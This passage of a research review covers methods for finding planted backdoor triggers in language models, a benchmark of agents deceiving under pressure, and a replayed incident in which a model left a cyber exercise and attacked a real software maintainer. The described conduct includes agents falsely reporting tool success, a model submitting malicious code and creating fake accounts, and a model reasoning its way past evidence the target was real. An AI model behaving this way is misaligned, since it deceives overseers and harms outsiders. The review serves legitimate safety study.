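When a model answers 71 without knowing Leila's amount, or uses her brother's 60 dollars, the failure has several possible causes. Each predicts a different response to a further change:

| Explanation | Further change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the original problem | Also change Ali's amount to 30 dollars | It answers 80, using the missing 100 dollars, or repeats 71 |
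| It assumes that every question has an answer | Warn it that some problems lack information | It stops inventing an amount |
| It assumes that every added fact matters | Tell it that some facts are irrelevant | It stops using the brother's money |
| Any number in the prompt becomes a likelier output | Replace the brother's money with "page 60" | The number 60 is just as likely to appear in its answer |

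An answer of 71 is good evidence of memory because nothing in the edited problem suggests 100 dollars. In other problems, a missing condition has an obvious default. *RealFin* (2026) removes conditions from finance questions and notes that a model may assume a default that happens to give the original answer. For example, a model asked what 1,000 dollars will grow to in two years at 5% interest, with no compounding period given, will answer 1,102.50 if it assumes yearly compounding. To distinguish this from memory, a researcher can remove the compounding period from a published problem that specifies monthly compounding, where the original answer is 1,104.94.

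The evidence is stronger that models assume a question is answerable. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on complete problems, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling missing conditions fell from 22.8 to 8.7. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. Simply telling a model to check for missing information helps. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, this instruction raised the share of refusals from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 65.8% for Qwen, but lowered accuracy on complete problems by about 3 points.

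The assumption can persist even when the model has an easy way to reject the question. *RealFin* replaced the original answer with "None of the above" in multiple-choice questions that lacked a condition, and models still often chose a specific answer.

Using an added fact can be reasonable, because people usually mention something in a question only if they think it matters. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives the example of a passage that doesn't say how many settlements the Normans controlled. When asked for the number, a model replies that the passage doesn't give it. But if the question says "given that" there were 12 settlements of 400 people each and asks for the total population, the model answers 4,800. Four models flagged an unsupported fact 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the question made it usable in this way.

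Madiraju acknowledges that the model may be reasoning conditionally, which seems a reasonable way to read the question, because models in the main experiment were never told to reject such facts. A fairer test would state that only the passage counts as evidence. Shi and colleagues found that telling models they could ignore irrelevant information improved accuracy, which suggests that some errors come from misunderstanding the task. However, a prompt that Madiraju tried as a remedy lowered accuracy by 22 points without improving detection, so instructions don't reliably solve the problem.

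A distractor can also affect the answer without the model treating it as relevant. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. The last test in the table therefore keeps the number 60 but removes its connection to Leila. If the model answers 101 when the problem mentions her brother's money but not when it mentions page 60, repetition alone can't explain the error.

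### From answers to circuits

These tests change only the input, so they don't show which components carry Leila's amount to the answer. One attention head might carry it, or several together, or the model might write the amount into its reasoning and read it back later.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended much more to distractors in arithmetic problems it got wrong than in those it got right, which suggests examining the heads that attend to distractors. But confusing problems might cause both the attention and the errors, and Xu's ablations showed that heads can attend to a condition without helping the model use it. A more direct test would patch in the suspected heads' activity from a run where neutral filler replaces the distractor, then check whether the model answers correctly.

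## Can the test find the conditions that set off unwanted behaviour?

In the math problems, the researchers knew which conditions the answer required, but someone investigating an unwanted behaviour usually doesn't know which conditions set it off. A model may handle almost every request properly and misbehave only in a rare situation, so the investigator has to work out which features of that situation matter, and how many.

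### Conditions that act only together

Suppose the deployment model has a hidden flaw. When a request has an urgent label and comes from a contractor, the model deploys the code even if the reviewer refused it. Requests can have 30 optional features, including these two. An investigator starts from a refused request with none of the features, tests each feature on its own, and gets "hold" all 30 times. The tests miss the flaw because neither feature triggers it without the other.

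Trying every pair would find the flaw in at most 435 inputs. If triggering it took three features, there would be 4,060 combinations to try, and the investigator doesn't know in advance how many features it takes. Switching each feature on at random half the time would work better here, because a quarter of the inputs would have both triggering features. But that requires a list of features, which ordinary text doesn't come with. In real traffic, if each condition appeared independently in one request in 1,000, both would appear together in one request in a million.

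Starting from a case that shows the behaviour is much easier. Suppose the logs contain a refused request with 12 of the features that the model deployed anyway. The investigator removes each feature in turn, and the answer changes to "hold" only when the label or the contractor is gone. This takes 12 inputs however many conditions have to act together. If the request had 1,000 features, the halving search used in junta testing could find the two that matter in about 20 inputs. The investigator then adds only those two to the plain request to check whether they are enough to set off the behaviour.

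Removing features one at a time can miss a trigger when another feature can substitute for it, as the word "immediately" can for the urgent label. The investigator can avoid this by leaving out every feature whose removal made no difference, instead of restoring it before the next test. The order of removal then determines which substitute remains. The search has to start from a case of the unwanted behaviour, and it can find only triggers present in that case.

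### Searching for a first case

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a way to find promising cases without knowing the trigger or seeing the model misbehave:

1. Take the suspect model and a public model that is probably clean.
2. Train the public model on several thousand ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's.
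3. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activity differs.

The training prompts almost never include the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. A large difference between the two models on a new prompt suggests that the suspect is computing something that ordinary prompts don't require.

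To test this, they planted conditional behaviours in four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of the training data. About half of the rest were prompts with the trigger, paired with the unwanted answer. The other half were near misses, which resembled the trigger but were paired with ordinary answers. For the first behaviour in the table, a near miss could be a prompt that mentions Harry Potter without expressing any obsession. Near misses train a model to give the unwanted answer only when the full trigger is present. They also make the behaviour harder to find from the model's outputs alone, because prompts that almost match the trigger get ordinary answers.

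The last two columns show how far the difference in activity was above the average for ordinary prompts, in standard deviations.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Makes sexist remarks | Overt racism from the user | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Becomes romantic | Acute distress from the user | 7.7 | 0.9 |
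| Favours redistribution of wealth | A policy question and a claimed federal position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The last behaviour appears only when a user both asks a policy question and claims to work for the federal government. Either condition alone gets an ordinary answer. Its trigger prompts stood out less from their near misses than those of the other behaviours here, and less than those of four further models in which other groups had planted triggers.

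The investigator must recognise the trigger from the top of the ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without information about the planted behaviours. For the two-condition model, the top 5% included "discussing education policy" (3.1 standard deviations above average) and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" (3.0). The researchers conclude that the method recovers both halves of the trigger.

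That reading is generous, because a civil rights lawyer need not work for the government and the ranking doesn't show that the two topics have to appear together. The top ten scored 0.32 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. The other three planted behaviours scored 0.54 to 0.74, and a random order would score about 0.02.

Even so, the method can pick up a single condition that a search of outputs would miss, because one condition alone can change the model's activity without changing its answer. This is probably because the model has to detect each condition before it can combine them. The ranking also makes a search for pairs practical. The 518 groups form 133,903 pairs, but the 26 groups in the top 5% form only 325, few enough for an investigator to write prompts for every pair and read the answers. Haselhorst and colleagues outline an automated search in which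 a language model proposes prompts with and without a suspected feature, but they did not evaluate it.

The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers specified a few prompt groups close to the triggers, and Claude also judged which groups were relevant. The method helps less with a trigger such as an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

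### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

Once an investigator has a trigger, they can look for the internal components that respond to it and determine which of those affect the output. The Gaperon family of English–French language models is convenient for studying this because its developers planted harmless triggers in the training data. Three Latin-sounding words after an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German.

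Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model with its three words in all six orders. The exact order mostly did not matter. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the others, and 69.8% of the time with the words completely reversed. But each word consists of three tokens, and when the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, the circuit that carries the signal showed almost no activity. According to the researchers, attention heads in the early layers assemble each word and then add the three results together at the last token.

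The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that language probes miss. Over roughly ten layers, probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the activity as English, even though the model was about to write French. Corrupting the activity at the last token in any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present there. However, the corruption also damaged the model's ordinary abilities, so it did not separate the signal from the other activity in those layers.

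Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to isolate it with features from sparse autoencoders. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary requests for translation and with random text from the training data. Without the translation requests, a feature that responds to any request for French would look like a trigger detector. They scored each feature with F1, which reaches 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison text.

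A high F1 score shows that a feature detects the trigger. To test whether it also controls the language, the researchers removed features from triggered prompts and added them to prompts without the trigger. Features from attention and MLP outputs often detected the trigger reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the language switch and adding them rarely caused it. Features from the residual stream had much stronger effects.

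The type of autoencoder mattered too. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, two types both produced features with a perfect F1:

| Best result with each type | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompts without the trigger that switch to French when a feature is added | 89% | 2% |
| Fall in switching when features are removed, in percentage points | 79 | 6 |

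The best scores for one type can come from different training runs, but the contrast still shows that recognising a trigger perfectly is weak evidence that a feature controls the behaviour. The failure of the Matryoshka features to change the language also doesn't show that the model ignores the trigger, because both autoencoders describe the same model. The removal results are fairly trustworthy because Antoun and colleagues counted them only if the model still switched languages at least half the time when it ran on the autoencoder's reconstruction with nothing removed. The Sudoku experiment by Rodrigues and Kang lacked this control.

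An investigator can use a feature that only recognises the trigger to flag suspicious inputs and so find a first case. To explain or prevent the behaviour, the investigator needs a feature that affects the output.

### Conditions that make deception more likely

Planted triggers are artificial. In ordinary use, the conditions that matter may be familiar ones, such as a deadline. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks for AI agents, models that act through software tools. The two versions of a task differ in one condition, which is one of four kinds:

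- pressure, such as a warning that a missed deadline will lead to replacement
- incentive, such as a reward for a high ranking
- opportunity, such as a system that checks only whether attachments are present
- conflict, such as an instruction to preserve a conclusion that new evidence contradicts

The neutral version has a routine requirement where the other version has the added condition, so the two don't differ simply because one has extra text. A response counts as deceptive if it misrepresents facts the agent had, for instance by reporting a successful download after the tool returned an error. The table shows the percentage of deceptive responses without and with the added condition, for all four kinds combined.

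| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19 → 78 | 7 → 44 | 51 → 99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 → 81 | 4 → 22 | 22 → 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 → 46 | 11 → 27 | 6 → 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 → 37 | 2 → 32 | 2 → 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 → 67 | 13 → 28 | 55 → 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 → 36 | 22 → 68 | 53 → 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 → 36 | 20 → 64 | 58 → 83 |
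| Grok 4.5 | 6 → 55 | 5 → 40 | 3 → 100 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5 → 27 | 2 → 11 | 33 → 94 |

The rate rose for every model on every kind of task. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 was among the most honest models in the neutral version and the most deceptive once a condition was added, so testing only the neutral version would have given it a badly misleading rank. Because the figures combine all four kinds of condition, they don't show which ones a particular model responds to.

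Adding one condition to a neutral task works here, though it resembles the mistake of the search that found nothing, because the neutral tasks already contain much of what deception requires. For example, when a tool fails, it fails in both versions of the task, so the agent has something to hide in both. Pressure might have no effect on an agent whose tools all worked. The design would still miss a behaviour that required two added conditions, such as a reward and a lack of checks.

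The increases show that the output depends on the added conditions, but not why. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies having done so, although nothing in the program makes it more likely to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that don't. In DecepEval, a researcher could apply the same pressure after a tool has succeeded. If false reports of failure rose as much as false reports of success, the pressure would only be making the reports less accurate.

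### Replaying a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, started from a real incident. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network and left internet access on. In the most serious run, the model went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

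The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", which suggests that it attacked because it treated them as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a written summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, edited it, and let the model continue with simulated tools that had no connection to the internet.

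They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 edits stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays per model at each of nine levels, from no added edits to all 16. Mythos 5 attacked about as often at every level, and with all 16 edits it attacked in all 25 replays. That result would have had less than a 5% chance if the true attack rate were below 89%. The word "persona" was therefore not necessary for the attack to continue, and the statements about the maintainer did not measurably reduce the attack rate.

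The model attacked much less often, in only 3 of 25 replays, when the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". That section repeated that the maintainer was real and out of scope, so the instruction wasn't the only difference. But the summary already contained both facts, so the instruction is the likely cause of the drop. Three attacks despite an explicit instruction is still a serious failure.

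### Did the model disbelieve the statement?

Even when the prompt says the target is real, the model may produce its output as if that were false. The attack rate alone can't distinguish this case from one where the output doesn't depend on whether the target is real.

Some results point to rejection. In another experiment, Mythos 5 could investigate the maintainer before giving a verdict. It concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while most other models usually concluded the opposite. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after each step of the replays with all 16 edits, and it answered that the maintainer was simulated more often the further the attack had gone. Another model judged that the tool results counted against a connection to the exercise in 18 of 25 replays and in favour of a connection in only one, so new evidence doesn't explain this trend.

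Other results are hard to explain by disbelief alone. With about four or more edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked just as often. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in conditions where they gave this answer. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. In many attacks, the model never considered harm to real people in its written reasoning.

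Järviniemi and colleagues think the model used a form of motivated reasoning, accepting conclusions that allowed the task to continue even when the evidence was against them. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer. One cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although such files are common in projects run by people. Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should produce some errors in the other direction. This is good evidence of bias in the answers, but weaker evidence about what caused the attack, because a model can produce a justification without having relied on it.

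Asking the model separately can't settle the matter either. Shkolnikov points out that a question adds text to the input and so changes the model's internal state before it answers. The question about harm may have introduced a consideration that had no effect when the model was continuing its task.

A simpler possibility is that the model mostly follows the plan in its summary. Even after the edits, the summary listed further steps against the project among the model's next steps, which could mask the effect of any fact about the maintainer. Removing those steps while varying whether the maintainer is real would test this. If the statement then lowered the attack rate, the model must have been able to use it.

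Obstacles can also hide a tendency. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mainly about practical barriers, not harm or the limits of the task. In the replay, which began after Mythos 5 had overcome such barriers, GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack. Its score of zero therefore clearly depended on where the test began, though the barriers may not be the whole explanation, because the replay also started with an attack in progress.

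Newer Anthropic models rarely or never attempted delivery in those scenarios, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion.
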